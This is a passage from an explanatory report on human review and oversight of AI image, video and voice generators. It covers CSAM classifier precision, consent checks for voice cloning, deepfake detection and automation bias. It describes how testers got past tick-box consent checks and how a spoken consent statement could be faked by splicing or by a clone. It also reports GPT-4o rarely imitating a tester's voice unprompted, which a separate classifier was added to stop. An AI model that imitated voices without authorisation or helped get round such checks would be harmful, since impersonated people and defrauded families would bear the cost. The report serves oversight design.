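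If the figures hold elsewhere, a team that spends 100 hours a week on flagged images could do the same work in about 52. It could also lower the threshold and spend the spare hours reviewing images the classifier would otherwise have let through.

In *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out a gap in the test results that OpenAI published with the tool. The classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. However careful they were, reviewers who saw only the images this signal flagged would miss about 39 of every 100 abuse images tagged as showing Black people, and 10 to 16 of every 100 in the other groups.

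The racial tags are estimates based on American categories, and the gap in real use depends on how closely the test images resemble real ones. Lowering the threshold for everyone would catch more of the missed images, but how far it would close the gap is unclear. Rodriguez and colleagues want OpenAI to investigate the cause, but they also credit it for publishing the figures, because the makers of competing classifiers publish no such card. Tech Policy Press counts fewer than five commercial classifiers for previously unknown CSAM, so companies have few alternatives to compare with OpenAI's.

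OpenAI makes human review a condition of using the tool. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) says an organisation must be able to review flagged content and report it to NCMEC before OpenAI will approve its application. ROOST makes Coop, a free program that does both. UA.News adds that OpenAI won't give the classifier to individual developers who lack training in this kind of review. The condition seems reasonable even with the better precision. If a company forwarded every alert automatically, at a confirmation rate of 72%, 28 of every 100 reports would concern images that a reviewer would not have confirmed as new CSAM.

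### Reporting to the authorities

United States law requires online services to report apparent CSAM through NCMEC's CyberTipline when they learn of it, including when a reviewer confirms it. OpenAI says its reports may contain the material itself and information about the user and the child, and that NCMEC reviews them before sending them to law enforcement. It advises other companies to include enough detail to identify the suspect and the right jurisdiction, such as IP addresses and device IDs. Without this information, investigators may have no leads. OpenAI also advises companies to keep their records in case the police ask for more.

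Runway, which develops video generators, has staff manually review everything flagged and report all the CSAM they confirm. It made 516 reports in 2025, about ten a week.

Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* puts OpenAI's total at 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025, up from 947 in the first half of 2024. At ten minutes each, checking the 2025 reports, about 2,900 a week, would occupy about 16 people working the same 30-hour week as before. Even a very large developer could therefore afford to have a person check every report. Clearing away the false alarms first costs more, which is why the classifier's precision matters so much.

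These totals don't show which company's generator is safer. OpenAI's figure includes users' uploads as well as their requests, and the company may send several reports about one user or file. The figure also counts supplemental reports, which OpenAI sends when it has more information about especially serious cases, such as continuing abuse of a child. A total can rise because of more users, better detection or more abuse, and the total alone doesn't show which.

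### Review duties and appeals

China's rules on "deep synthesis", its legal term for technology that produces synthetic media, have been in force since January 2023. Article 10 requires providers to review users' inputs and the generated results by technical or manual means. That wording lets a company comply with filters alone, without a human reviewer. Article 12 requires convenient channels for users' appeals and public complaints, with published procedures and time limits.

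The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, except those exempt as small businesses, to have qualified staff supervise decisions on users' moderation appeals. Platforms can't leave these decisions to automation alone. The duty applies to services that spread users' material to the public, so it would apply more readily to a video feed like Sora's than to a generator that shows each picture only to the person who asked for it.

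Appeals matter because routing rules sometimes flag innocent people. A mother might upload a photograph of her children on a beach and ask for a sunnier sky, and a classifier might flag her for CSAM. OpenAI's new measures in ChatGPT include deleting a flagged conversation and suspending the user for 24 hours. If she appeals and the company takes two days to reply, the suspension will already be over. The reviewer also needs a copy of the photograph and the request to check the decision. Many people in her position would be too embarrassed to appeal, so a company can't assume that few appeals mean few false alarms.

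The depicted person should be able to appeal too. If the first reviewer decides that a picture of a woman in underwear breaks no rule, the woman should be able to take the case to a second reviewer at the company. She can explain that she is the person in the picture and never agreed to the edit, which the picture alone couldn't show.

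## How can a developer check consent to use a real person's voice or face?

A woman who appeals against a picture of herself can tell the reviewer that she never agreed to it, but only after someone has made it. To find out sooner, a developer has to ask about consent before generation, because the finished file doesn't show whether she agreed.

A safety classifier that examines only the audio can't tell whether a person agreed to have their voice cloned. Suppose a cloned voice says, "Mum, I've had an accident and I need money today." A film company might have made the clip for a scene with the actor's agreement, or a stranger might have cloned her voice from her online videos to defraud her mother. The two files could be identical. In its card for Sora 2, OpenAI describes the unauthorised use of a likeness as "highly context dependent".

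Filters can still block some uses regardless of consent. In OpenAI's Sora 2 tests, its filters blocked 98.4% of sexual content that used a person's likeness. But they would be little help against a video that isn't sexual, such as one in which a user's colleague announces her resignation. To judge that video, the developer needs to know whether she agreed, what she agreed to and whether she has since changed her mind.

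### The tick-box

Many products only ask users to tick a box confirming that they have the right to use the voice. A ticked box doesn't show that the speaker consented, because nobody at the company reviews the request and the speaker is never told about it. It may help the company close a user's account later, since the user can't claim not to have known the rule.

In March 2025, the American organisation Consumer Reports tested how easily people could get past such checks. Its *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* covers products from Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. The researchers tried to clone a Consumer Reports employee's voice from existing audio, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify required only a ticked box or a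 similar declaration. Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) adds that the audio was publicly accessible and that these four products had no technical means of ensuring the speaker had consented.

Consumer Reports found that Descript and Resemble AI had somewhat better safeguards than some other voice-cloning products, though not foolproof ones. Descript asked the researchers to read and record a consent statement, but they found this easy to bypass.

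A test of six products with one employee's voice shows that a tick-box won't stop someone who is willing to lie, but it can't show how often people clone voices without permission. The results are also more than a year and a half old, and companies can change their sign-up steps quickly, so ElevenLabs and the others may ask for more now. Consumer Reports wants companies to add a technical check of the speaker's consent, and argues that products with minimal safeguards may already break consumer protection law.

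### The spoken statement

A developer can start by asking for a recording in which the speaker consents. Microsoft does this in both of its voice-cloning services, professional voice and personal voice. The speaker gives her first and last name and says she is aware that a named company will use recordings of her voice to create and use a synthetic version of it. The statement must be in the same language as the recordings the customer supplies for the clone.

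The developer can then compare the statement with those recordings. Speaker-matching software turns each recording into a list of numbers representing how the person sounds, and calculates how close the two lists are. If they are close enough, the same person is probably speaking in both. Someone has to set the threshold, and a reviewer can listen to the doubtful pairs.

A match is still weaker evidence than it seems. Customers can send Microsoft the statement as an audio file, so Microsoft's staff may not hear the speaker say it live. A dishonest customer might splice the statement together from other recordings or have a voice clone read it. They could make the clone with a product that only asks customers to tick a box confirming consent, then use it to pass the check at a stricter company. As long as such products exist, spoken statements are easier to fake at every company.

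Speakers also say only that they are "aware" that a company will clone their voice, which isn't quite the same as agreeing to it. The statement sets no limits on how the company may use the clone or for how long, but an actor who agreed to a bakery advert hasn't agreed to a political one. Her contract has to set those limits, and Microsoft can't enforce them by comparing recordings. Microsoft does stop customers from changing the speaker's or company's name on a consent record after creating it, which makes it harder to reuse one person's consent for somebody else.

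OpenAI's *Text to speech* describes similar rules for custom voices. The customer supplies one recording of the voice actor reading a set consent phrase and another for the model to imitate. According to OpenAI's *Create voice*, a request to make a voice from a sample must include the ID of a consent recording, so customers can't skip this step.

Any OpenAI API customer can also create a voice from a written description, and OpenAI requires no consent recording because there is no sample. A customer could try to imitate a particular actor by describing a gravelly old American who narrates documentaries. OpenAI forbids impersonation and warns that different customers may end up with similar voices, but a check on uploaded recordings can't detect a resemblance in a voice made from text. If the actor complains, a reviewer will have to listen to both voices and judge the resemblance.

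### Live challenges and identity documents

In a live challenge, the user has to do something she can't have recorded beforehand. For example, the product might show her six random digits and give her ten seconds to read them aloud while turning her head towards the camera. Software then compares her face and voice with the sample. If she passes, the person in the sample was probably present, which a recorded statement can't show. She may still have been under pressure from someone off camera, and an impostor could use a fast enough voice generator to read out the digits.

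An identity document tells the company who its user is, which makes it easier to ban him or help the police find him. But a man with a valid passport can still upload a recording of his colleague. To check that the voice is the user's own, the company has to compare the passport photograph with a live picture of his face and hear him speak at the same time. Software can do most of this, but a person is useful when the scan is blurred, the photograph is old or the name on the passport differs from the one in the spoken statement.

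### Applications and protected lists

With gated access, a company decides which customers may clone voices. OpenAI, for example, limits custom voices to eligible customers and tells those who want one to contact its sales team about eligibility and the request process (*Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, 2026). The announcement doesn't include the criteria or identify who makes the decision. As with a product release, the decision-maker should be someone whose pay doesn't depend on approving the request.

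A reviewer can ask an applicant what the voice is for, who will hear it and how the company will handle complaints, none of which a voice match would reveal. Approval means the applicant's answers were acceptable, but it doesn't show that any particular speaker agreed, so OpenAI also requires the consent recording.

A developer can keep a list of protected people and refuse to imitate them, whatever the user claims. At Sora 2's launch, OpenAI refused to make videos of public figures from text prompts, except for those who had set up their own likeness in the app. Sora also blocked attempts to generate music imitating living artists. Someone at the company has to decide who counts as a public figure and what to do when a person asks for protection.

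A blocklist can protect presidents and singers, but not someone's colleague whom the developer has never heard of. To protect private people as well, the developer would need a database of the faces and voices of people who have never used its product, and most of them would probably object to being in it.

### Sora's likeness controls

Until OpenAI closed the Sora app in April 2026, a user could record her face and voice as a "character" (first called a "cameo"). She could choose who could use the character and revoke their access at any time. She could also see every video it appeared in, including other users' drafts, and delete or report any of them. A stricter optional setting limited both major changes to her appearance and videos that put her in embarrassing situations.

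This arrangement put the depicted person on the loop for her own likeness. She knew what she had agreed to better than any hired reviewer could. But she had to keep checking, without pay, and the other user might have recorded a draft from his screen before she deleted it.

People who had never opened the app depended on OpenAI's other rules, which changed. When the app launched in September 2025, OpenAI blocked videos of real people who hadn't opted in through the cameo feature. By March 2026, users could make videos from photographs of family and friends if they declared that the people pictured had consented. OpenAI applied stricter filters to these videos than to characters, and even stricter ones if the person looked young. It also added a watermark whenever users shared the videos.

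The filters may well have stopped the worst results. But OpenAI had replaced the depicted person's consent with the uploader's assurance that the person had agreed, a kind of check Consumer Reports had criticised a year earlier. OpenAI described the right to see and delete drafts only for characters. A man could have uploaded his colleague's photograph, ticked the box and made the resignation video without her ever finding out.

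### Withdrawing consent

A speaker may change her mind because the job has ended or because she dislikes what the company has done with her voice. Her options depend largely on how the developer checked her consent in the first place, since some checks leave her with no account and no record. A developer could arrange withdrawal like this:

| Check | Where a person decides | How the speaker or depicted person withdraws |
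|---|---|---|
| Tick-box | Only after a complaint | She complains through a public form, and a reviewer compares her voice or face with the clone |
| Spoken statement | When the match is doubtful | She quotes her consent record, and the developer disables the voice linked to it |
| Live challenge | When a genuine user fails | She repeats the challenge to prove the request is hers |
| Identity document | When the scan or name is unclear | She uses the document to prove who she is if she has lost her account |
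| Application for access | Before the customer can clone anyone | She asks the developer to disable the voice, and a reviewer can close the customer's access if it keeps using her |
| Protected list | When adding a name or allowing an exception | She cancels any exception she has agreed to |

Deleting the recording that proves a person's consent may not delete the voice made with it. OpenAI's API has a command to delete a consent recording, according to MetaCPAN's *OpenAPI::Client::OpenAI::Path::audio-voice_consents-consent_id*, a third-party copy of the specification. The command's description doesn't mention what happens to a voice that the customer has already made with that recording. The safest design would disable the voice first and keep the record of consent until any dispute is over.

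Disabling the voice won't remove an advert that a shop is already playing, so she'll have to ask the shop to take it down.

### When a live voice goes wrong

All these checks happen before someone uses the voice. But a model that speaks in real time can also switch to a voice nobody chose. OpenAI saw this happen in 2024 while testing GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode.

OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) includes a recording in which the model shouts "No!" and continues in a voice resembling the tester's, though the tester hadn't asked it to. OpenAI saw this rarely, and linked some cases to short, often inaudible messages from users, such as when they coughed or used the model hands-free in a noisy car. GPT-4o could produce voices other than the ones OpenAI had chosen because it generated sound directly.

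To deal with this, OpenAI trained the model on examples that used the approved voices, which it had made with voice actors. It also ran a separate classifier during the conversation to compare the output with the voice the user had selected. If the two didn't match, the system blocked the audio and ended the conversation.

A developer can handle consent with a classifier that compares generated speech with one approved voice and treats any other voice as an error. The classifier doesn't have to recognise the millions of people who never agreed. The same method could work for a custom voice, with the actor's approved sample as the reference.

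In OpenAI's tests, the classifier caught every meaningful change of voice, a recall of 1.0. The tests included other preset voices, clips in which the model had copied a voice from the prompt, and human samples. Precision was 0.96 in English and 0.95 across about 20 other widely spoken languages. OpenAI doesn't give the number of clips, so the perfect recall could come from a few dozen clips or many thousands. It also doesn't define a meaningful change or say how many words a listener would hear before the cut-off.

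The precision figures probably understate how disruptive the system was, because wrong voices are rarer in ordinary use than in a test designed to include them. If half the test conversations contained a wrong voice, the classifier would have flagged about 42 of every 1,000 normal ones. At that rate, if only one conversation in 1,000 went wrong in ordinary use, the system would end about 42 normal conversations for each one it was right to end. The true number could be quite different, because OpenAI doesn't report the mix in its test. OpenAI does acknowledge that the system may end more non-English conversations than necessary.

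That may be acceptable in ChatGPT, where the user can start again. It would be a more serious problem on another company's telephone line, where the caller might be trying to change a hospital appointment.

The newer GPT-Live models listen and speak at the same time. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), they use predefined voices in ChatGPT and have safeguards against imitating a real person. Since 31 July, OpenAI has added a SynthID watermark to supported audio, which can help trace a recording afterwards but doesn't help the person listening during the call.

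OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (July 2026) describes responses to unsafe speech in general. The system can steer the model towards a safer answer, interrupt it, play a spoken warning or, in higher-risk cases, end the conversation. A false alarm disrupts the user much less if the system only steers the answer than if it ends the conversation.

Red teamers tested the models without these outer safeguards, and OpenAI lists voice cloning and impersonation among the areas where the models already complied with its policy. This suggests that training had reduced the problem, but OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts the testers made. The July card, unlike the 2024 one, gives no precision or recall for matching voices.

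OpenAI released GPT-Live-1.1 in ChatGPT on 15 October 2026. The accompanying card reports mixed safety results, according to press accounts. *OpenAI представила ИИ-модель GPT-Live-1.1*, on the Belarusian technology site kv.by, lists declines in sensitive content, users' mental health, emotional reliance on AI and violence. OpenAI ran these tests without the safeguards that protect the public versions. Diario TI's *OpenAI abarata los agentes de voz que esperan en silencio*, which relays another outlet's analysis, says the version for other companies' apps improved on GPT-Live-1 in eight safety categories, while the ChatGPT version became significantly worse in four. Neither article reports a result for voice imitation, and the way a model discusses violence could easily change without affecting whose voice it uses.

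### Privacy and exclusion

Strict checks have drawbacks for honest users. A woman who wants to clone her own voice might have to hand over a passport scan, a video of her face and a clean recording of her speech. Anyone who stole all three would have almost everything needed to impersonate her.

Some people with good reasons would also fail these checks. Someone who has lost her speech to motor neurone disease may want a synthetic voice made from old family videos, but she can't read a consent statement aloud, even though the voice is her own. A performer may work under a name that isn't on her passport, and a refugee may not have a passport. A satirist who wants to imitate a minister will never get the minister's consent. A developer could reasonably refuse to make a realistic voice for the satirist, who can still hire an impressionist, but it should find a way to help the others.

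Much of the privacy risk comes from collecting documents, which a developer often doesn't need. To clone a voice with permission, the developer has to know that the person in the sample agreed, and a live challenge can provide fairly good evidence of that without her legal name. The developer can delete the video of her face once the comparison is done, but should probably keep the spoken statement for as long as the voice is in use, in case she later says she never agreed. Documents make more sense for a customer who wants to clone many other people's voices. Users who choose a preset voice shouldn't have to prove anything.

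If the automatic check rejects someone, they need a way to reach a reviewer. The woman who has lost her speech could join a short video call, type her agreement and show that she is the person in the family videos. This needn't be expensive. If 50,000 people a month tried to clone their own voices and the software wrongly rejected 2% of them, 1,000 would need help. At ten minutes each, that is about 167 hours of work a month, which two reviewers could cover.

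## Do human reviewers catch what automated filters miss?

Developers give reviewers the cases that software handles badly, such as a cloned voice that partly matches a recording or a picture that may show a real person. Reviewers may handle these cases badly too, and how well they do depends on what the developer asks them to judge.

A reviewer might have to judge whether a photograph is real, whether a picture breaks the company's policy, or whether the generator has started to behave oddly even though each picture she sees looks acceptable on its own. She can often apply the policy without knowing if a camera or a model made the picture. For example, someone who can't tell a synthetic nude from a photograph can still see that it is a nude, so experiments on deepfakes reveal little about how well people apply a policy.

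### Telling synthetic media from real

A deepfake is synthetic media meant to pass for real, often to deceive someone. Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024), in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, pooled results from 56 papers with 86,155 participants. Guessing would be about 50% accurate.

| Medium | Results pooled | Average accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 8 | 62.1% | 38.2% to 83.2% |
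| Images | 18 | 53.2% | 42.1% to 64.6% |
| Video | 26 | 57.3% | 47.8% to 66.6% |
| Text | 15 | 52.0% | 37.4% to 65.9% |
| All | 67 | 55.5% | 48.9% to 62.1% |

Every interval includes 50%, so these data neither prove nor rule out that people are guessing. The interval for audio is so wide that listeners could be right four times out of five. Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, pooled 36 studies of still faces and concluded that people do beat chance, with an accuracy of 56.1%. The two averages are almost the same, and a reviewer with that accuracy would still misjudge about 44 faces in every 100.

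Recent generators seem to have made fakes harder for people to spot. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, showed student volunteers silent five-second clips of people speaking in public. The volunteers correctly identified 76.0% of the real clips, but only 52.6% of the fakes from seven recent video models. The same people identified 74.5% of the fakes in a dataset of swapped and animated faces.

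Detection rates varied widely between models. Volunteers recognised 76.5% of the clips from Grok Imagine 1.0 as fake, but only 25.2% of those LTX 2.3 had generated from a still image. They also called 24.0% of the real clips fake, so they apparently couldn't tell these LTX clips from real ones.

Detection software made different mistakes from the volunteers. Shykula and colleagues scored nine detectors on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Three detectors scored about 80 or more on the LTX clips, which volunteers mistook for real about three-quarters of the time. On the Grok Imagine clips, where people did well, eight of the nine scored below 50. A person and a detector could therefore catch some of each other's errors, but only if somebody knows which to believe about a given clip.

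Other experiments disagree about how poorly people detect AI-generated images. Pavão (2025) deliberately used difficult pictures in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, and the 165 participants were 54% accurate. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, people identified only 20% of synthetic faces as synthetic. But *What you see is not what you get anymore* cites a study in which more than 50,000 participants recognised 76% of synthetic photographs.

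Studies disagree even on which kinds of fakes are easiest to spot. Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, found that 87 viewers recognised 79% of videos generated from an image but only 43% of those generated from text. In *DF26*, however, people generally did worse on clips generated from an image.

Asking several people can help detect fake audio. In *Warning*, an experiment on speech deepfakes, individual listeners misjudged about a quarter of the clips, but their averaged answers were about as accurate as the best automated detectors. Giving listeners examples beforehand made almost no difference. Better voice generators may have made the task harder since then. *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) found that fabricated speeches were harder to spot when text-to-speech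 software produced the voice than when an actor did.

Training and tools help somewhat, but people using them were still wrong about a third of the time. Diel and colleagues found 65.1% accuracy in experiments that used feedback training, AI support or exaggerated versions of the fakes. Stockner and colleagues found 62.2% accuracy in experiments that tried to improve detection.

A developer rarely needs a reviewer to identify its own output, because it can search its records or look for its watermark. A reviewer's guess about whether a file is synthetic is more likely to matter when a user uploaded it. If she mistakes a real abuse picture for a synthetic one, the police may be slower to look for the child, so her impression alone shouldn't lower the priority of a report.

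### Applying a policy

Policies can be hard to apply even when it is clear what an image shows. TikTok's rules on sexually suggestive videos have 17 subcategories. One depends on whether an "inverted V" is visible around the breasts, and the expanded explanation of that phrase is nearly 1,000 words long.

*Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes TikTok's manual labelling as inaccurate and inconsistent. Its system accepts a model's label when the model is confident and sends the rest of the videos to people. The paper reports that the system cut human labour by 85% for inappropriate promotions but only 27% for sexually suggestive videos, while matching the quality of human annotators. That quality is a modest standard if the annotators' work was as poor as the company says. In a test with roughly equal numbers of violating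 and harmless videos, the best version of the model missed a quarter of the sexually suggestive videos.

When reviewers see a model's opinion, their accuracy depends partly on how it is presented. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked 450 people in Germany who weren't professional moderators to report illegal posts and choose the law each post broke. Some worked without help, while others had an AI that showed them either one suggested law with a reason or arguments for and against several laws. The researchers made the AI right about one illegal post and wrong about another.

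*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) used a fact-checking task and focused on items where the AI was unsure. It reports how accurate people were without AI help, with separate results for items the AI would have judged correctly and incorrectly.

| Task and help shown | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal posts: one suggestion with a reason | 86.7% | 46.0% |
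| Illegal posts: arguments for and against | 82.0% | 74.0% |
| Fact-checking: no AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Fact-checking: the AI's evidence without its verdict | 79.3% | 64.0% |

In the test with illegal posts, people who saw a single suggestion did 4.7 points better than those who saw arguments when the AI was right, and 28 points worse when it was wrong. The 4.7-point gap could be due to chance. If both gaps are real, arguments give better results overall when the AI is wrong more than 4.7 ÷ (4.7 + 28), or about 14%, of the time. Safety classifiers can easily be wrong more often than that. In the earlier worked example, 24 of the 40 images flagged at a threshold of 0.5 (60%) were harmless. The comparison is rough, because naming the wrong law isn't the same mistake as flagging a harmless picture. Decisions also took longer with arguments, at a median of 236 seconds compared with 204.

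*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that showing people the model's two leading answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right, but brought no significant gain when it was wrong. The results in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) are more encouraging. People checked requirements for court rulings with an AI assistant that was better at the task than they were, and they caught most of its mistakes. They gained more from its correct advice than they lost by following its errors.

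The main result of *Explainability and Hate Speech* (2024) concerns how fast social media moderators work. Structured explanations of why a post broke the rules saved them 1.34 seconds per post, while generic explanations made no difference. The posts were in English and contained no pictures.

The closest experiment to reviewing a generator's output comes from an advertising company. Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, had reviewers check AI-generated video adverts for mistakes, such as an extra pocket on a pair of trousers. When reviewers could see an AI's findings, a majority marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes. Two reviewers who later saw the same adverts without the findings marked 26% on average. One of the two had reviewed the adverts both ways, marking 57% of scenes with the findings and 19% without.

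The AI may have helped people find real defects they would have missed, led them to mark good scenes as defective, or both. Agarwaal and colleagues can't tell how much of each occurred, because they had no independent record of which scenes were defective.

Reviewers who had the AI's findings agreed with each other more on some tasks than on others. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.61 on product defects and 0.80 on which scenes to replace, but only 0.26 on scripts and 0.11 on where captions should go. Seeing the same findings may have increased their agreement. On scenes that more than one person reviewed, reviewers marked 29 product defects that the AI had missed, and in 26 of those cases only one reviewer noticed the defect.

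Human reviewers catch some of what software misses, but inconsistently. The clearest example is the adverts' scripts. Reviewers marked a problem with the script in 88 reviews, and in 60 of those the AI had passed it. They could find these problems because the company asked them about every script, whether or not the AI had flagged it.

### Noticing that the system has gone wrong

At the smaller developer described earlier, 20 reviewers share a weekly random sample that contains about two violations. If a filter update doubled the number of violating pictures that get through, and the sample then contained four, at least 16 reviewers would see none. The others would have no reason to find theirs unusual, so someone would have to add up the reviewers' counts to detect the increase.

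For the person watching the totals, the problem is instead that usually nothing happens. Mitchell and colleagues use research from several fields to apply the "irony of automation", from a 1983 paper by Bainbridge, to AI agents. The irony is that as a system does more by itself, its operator gets less practice and loses track of what it is doing, so she is least prepared when she has to step in.

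*Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which people oversaw drones. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their own actions and a crash. This is useful evidence about giving overseers real options, but it concerns how responsible people felt. The experiment didn't test people monitoring a media generator, so it can't show how quickly someone would notice a faulty filter. A developer could find out by replaying old data with a fault added and timing how long the person on duty takes to report it.

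### How review becomes a formality

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's answer instead of looking for evidence oneself. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that the bias is especially likely when the system is usually right, because people then have good reason to turn their attention elsewhere. If nothing bad happens for a while, they can fall into what psychologists call "learned carelessness".

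Overload produces a similar result. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve one request after another stop paying close attention. The reviewer who checked the adverts with and without the AI's findings may have experienced something like this. Without the findings, she marked the product as wrong in 25% of scenes in the first 20 adverts, 21% in the next 20 and 12% in the last 20, while her median time per advert fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. With the findings, her marking showed no such decline. This was an exploratory result from one person, but a company can easily check its own reviewers for the same pattern.

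Review is substantive if the reviewer examines the evidence and could reach a different decision from the system, and merely formal if the outcome would have been the same without her. In either case, the log may show her name, a time and the word "approved". A company can check which kind of review it has by adding cases that it knows the filter got wrong to her queue, unannounced, and seeing whether she corrects them.

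Automation bias can also make a filter look more accurate than it is. In the advert study, reviewers accepted 75% of the AI's findings about products. In a separate set of scenes, where the people labelling defects hadn't seen the AI's output, only 46% of its flags were correct. The adverts in the main study probably had more defects, so the 75% may be accurate. But the 72% of alerts that reviewers reportedly confirmed for OpenAI's CSAM classifier could also be inflated, unless they judged the images without knowing the scores.

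Sterz and colleagues suggest having reviewers decide before they see the system's answer. This is meant to avoid anchoring, where the answer influences which evidence people notice. Adding work to the review is riskier. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), an experiment with 2,784 participants, requiring people to correct the AI errors they flagged made them engage less and accept more wrong suggestions. If disagreeing takes much longer than agreeing, a tired reviewer has a reason to agree. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably, so a company might benefit from testing reviewers before it assigns the work.

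### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues argue that a person oversees a system effectively only if she meets four conditions. She needs the causal power to change the system or its effects, and epistemic access, which is enough knowledge of the situation to choose the right action. She also needs the self-control to decide on an action and carry it out, and fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to reduce the risk while taking other people's interests into account. In their view, the first three make her morally responsible for what happens, but she can still do the job badly if she doesn't care about it.

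A human reviewer might see a flagged image only after the user has received it. For example, she might be shown a picture of a woman in underwear, a score of 0.62, and buttons to allow or block it, an hour after it was sent to the man who requested it. She can't remove the copy on his phone. She would have more control if she could suspend his account or hold such pictures before he sees them.

Her screen also doesn't show the photograph he uploaded or the twelve earlier requests the system refused. Without them, the picture would look like a clothing advert even to a better-trained reviewer.

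A reviewer who spends ten seconds on each image judges about 2,000 in five and a half hours, and by then she may no longer be looking carefully. Telling her to concentrate is unlikely to help much, but a shorter session might. If her bonus depends on how many images she clears, she has a motive to press whichever button is quicker. Having to write a report whenever she overrules the filter could likewise give her a motive to agree with it. Sterz and colleagues warn that people may leave an output alone if they expect trouble justifying a change.

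These conditions help identify why a review fails, which matters because a missing photograph and a bad bonus scheme need different fixes. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge a reviewer needs, because that depends on the setting, so a company still has to measure whether its reviewers catch violations.

### Reviewers' welfare

Reviewing abuse material can harm the people who do it. OpenAI advises companies to provide training, support and a well-being programme for people who review child sexual abuse material, and to use tools that limit unnecessary exposure. It doesn't recommend a maximum number of review hours or report how well such programmes work.

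*Large Language Models for Automatic Detection of Sensitive Topics* (2024) describes interviews with 16 Reddit moderators, which indicated that an automatic tool spared them emotional labour and routine work. However, maintaining the tool took time from skilled moderators, who were already scarce. Sixteen interviews can't establish how often reviewers of abuse images become ill or which protections prevent it.

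A more precise classifier won't necessarily help reviewers. With OpenAI's new one, they would see about as much abuse as before and fewer harmless pictures. If the company also halved the team's hours, reviewers would see nearly twice as many abuse images per hour. The company could instead use the saved time to give them breaks.

Companies can also blur an image until the reviewer chooses to reveal part of it, show it in greyscale, mute the sound, limit daily exposure or rotate people between queues. Rotation could also help reviewers stay attentive, which is why Mitchell and colleagues recommend it. But each measure might make reviewers less accurate. Blurring may hide the detail that shows a person is a child, greyscale can make blood look like mud, and rotation may put someone with less practice on a difficult queue.

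Experiments on deepfakes and adverts can't show how large these losses are, or how much distress the measures prevent. A company could measure the loss of accuracy by having reviewers judge some images blurred and others unblurred, then comparing the error rates. It should use ordinary nudity and violence, because nobody should have to look at child abuse to test a blur setting. To learn whether blurring protects reviewers, it would also have to ask them how they are over a period of months, without putting their jobs at risk.

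### Green's objection

Some critics think requiring human oversight can make matters worse. Sterz and colleagues cite Ben Green, who analysed 41 policy documents from around the world and criticised their reliance on human oversight. His argument starts from evidence that people often fail to notice a system's errors. If a rule still treats a person's presence as a safeguard, an organisation can use that person to justify adopting a system that would otherwise be too flawed. For example, a developer might release a photo-editing feature with weak filters because reviewers will check whatever the filters flag. Green wants organisations to show that people can oversee a system before anyone relies on that oversight.

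In *LAAF*, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 122 studies on accountability for applications built on language models. They found that the literature often refers to human oversight without specifying who reviews, what evidence they use or what authority they have to overrule the system. Most of the proposed safeguards were backed by argument, with little measurement of whether they worked.

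Companies can design human review well and test it. Sterz and colleagues cite cases in which operators identified a system's errors, and training that shows people such errors in advance. They also describe a method in which software proposes a set of possible answers that is very likely to include the right one. If the set contains only one answer, the software decides. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. On some tasks, this has been more accurate than letting people choose freely. The fact-checking experiment, in which people did better with the AI's evidence alone, also suggests that changing what reviewers see on screen can improve their review.

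These results show that review can work, but mostly in fields far from image generation, and they don't show that it works at any particular company. They are all consistent with Green's demand for evidence first. A developer deciding whether to release a feature should therefore assume that reviewers add nothing to the filters until it has measured what they add. An untested review team doesn't justify releasing a feature that would be too dangerous with the filters alone.

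### What people should keep

Human reviewers should decide cases that depend on facts outside the file. A woman who says she never agreed to a picture, a charity that wants a medical illustration and a mother whose beach photograph was flagged all need someone who can ask questions and weigh the answers. A person should also check before a company accuses a user of a crime. In such cases a second reviewer is worth the expense, provided they decide without seeing the first reviewer's verdict.

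Reviewers should also keep checking a random sample, and for at least part of it they shouldn't see any score until they have recorded their own judgement.

Software is better than people at tracing a file to the generator that made it and at spotting changes in the weekly totals. But when a total jumps, a person has to find out whether the cause is a broken filter, a new trick for getting past it, or a harmless trend such as more swimwear pictures. A reviewer who also has to clear 2,000 images that day won't have time to investigate.

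## Which numbers show whether oversight works?

Most companies already count flags, complaints and closed accounts, but raw counts are hard to interpret. If the number of blocked requests doubles, the filters may have improved, or twice as many men may be asking for nude pictures of their colleagues. Rates remove some of this ambiguity, as long as readers know what the company divided by what.

The useful measures cover the filters, the harm that reaches users, the reviewers and the speed of the response:

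| Group | Measure | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Filters | Recall | Violating items caught ÷ all violating items |
| Filters | Precision | Violating items flagged ÷ all items flagged |
| Filters | Wrongful blocking rate | Harmless items blocked ÷ all harmless items |
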